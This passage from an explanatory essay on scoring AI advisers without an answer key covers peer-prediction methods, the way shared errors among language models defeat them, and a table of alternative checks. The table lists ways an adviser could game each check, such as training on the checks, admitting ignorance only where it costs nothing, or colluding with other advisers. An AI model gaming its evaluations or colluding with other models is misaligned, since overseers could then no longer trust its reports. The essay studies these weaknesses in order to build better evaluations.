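The evaluator can count all three frequencies without an answer key, then solve for the three unknowns. Beyond that, the evaluator only needs to know whether "yes" or "no" is more often true, because otherwise honest advisers would look the same as advisers who reversed every answer. Liu and Chen report that the resulting scores approximated the true Brier scores well in a forecasting competition between people.

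The method fails when models make the same mistakes. Suppose 60% of the true answers are "yes" and each of three models gets 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, a given model answers "yes" 56% of the time, a given pair both do 40% of the time, and all three do 31% of the time. Solving the equations then gives the correct error rate of 20%. If the models make exactly the same mistakes, all three frequencies are 56%, and the equations give an error rate of zero, with "yes" true 56% of the time. If each model states 99% confidence in every answer, its estimated Brier score is 0.0001, close to perfect, but its true score is 0.196. The truth serum can't detect shared errors either. If every model gives the same wrong answer and expects the others to give it too, each scores ln(1/1), or zero.

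Real models share many mistakes, though not all. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Across pairs of models, average errors had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values. Models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than others, so choosing models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. The study didn't cover large models or stated confidence.

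Some proposals for language models underestimate this difficulty. Models that run separately can still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same faulty data, yet *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) argues that running them separately makes their reports independent given the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace a different assumption, that all participants start with the same prior beliefs. The theorem concerns the incentive to be honest, so a pool of honest models could still repeat the same error.

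### Where admissions of ignorance fit

Admissions of ignorance belong among these substitutes, since they too offer some evidence about an adviser before anyone knows the outcome.

| | What it needs | What it can detect | How an adviser can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions of ignorance | Someone listening | Signs of candour | Admit ignorance where it loses nothing |
| Similar settled questions | Verified outcomes, and calibration that carries over | Overconfidence and underconfidence | Train on the settled questions |
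| Expert panel | Known error rates, and errors independent of the adviser's | Miscalibration on average | Repeat what the panel already believes |
| Consistency checks | Logically related questions | Contradictions | Say 50%, or train on the checks |
| Other advisers' reports | Several advisers with independent errors | Errors that the others don't share | Collude with the others |

An admission of ignorance is the easiest of these to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because it may reflect knowledge, candour or an instruction in the prompt. A consistency check is almost as easy. A patient can ask how likely an operation is to succeed and later, in a new conversation, how likely it is to fail. If the answers are 90% and 30%, at least one is wrong, because they should add up to 100%. Such a conflict is more conclusive than an admission of ignorance because it shows an error regardless of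 how candid the adviser is.

Consistency checks can test an "I don't know" directly, while the other methods can't score one unless the evaluator turns it into a number. If a model says it doesn't know whether two drugs interact, it shouldn't be 95% sure in another conversation that they are safe together. The evaluator can reword each question, or ask about the opposite, and count how often the model still says it doesn't know. The small model that Moon trained, which lost its caution when told to be brief, would fail badly. A model that always says "I don't know" would pass, so the evaluator also needs to include some questions the model should be able to answer.
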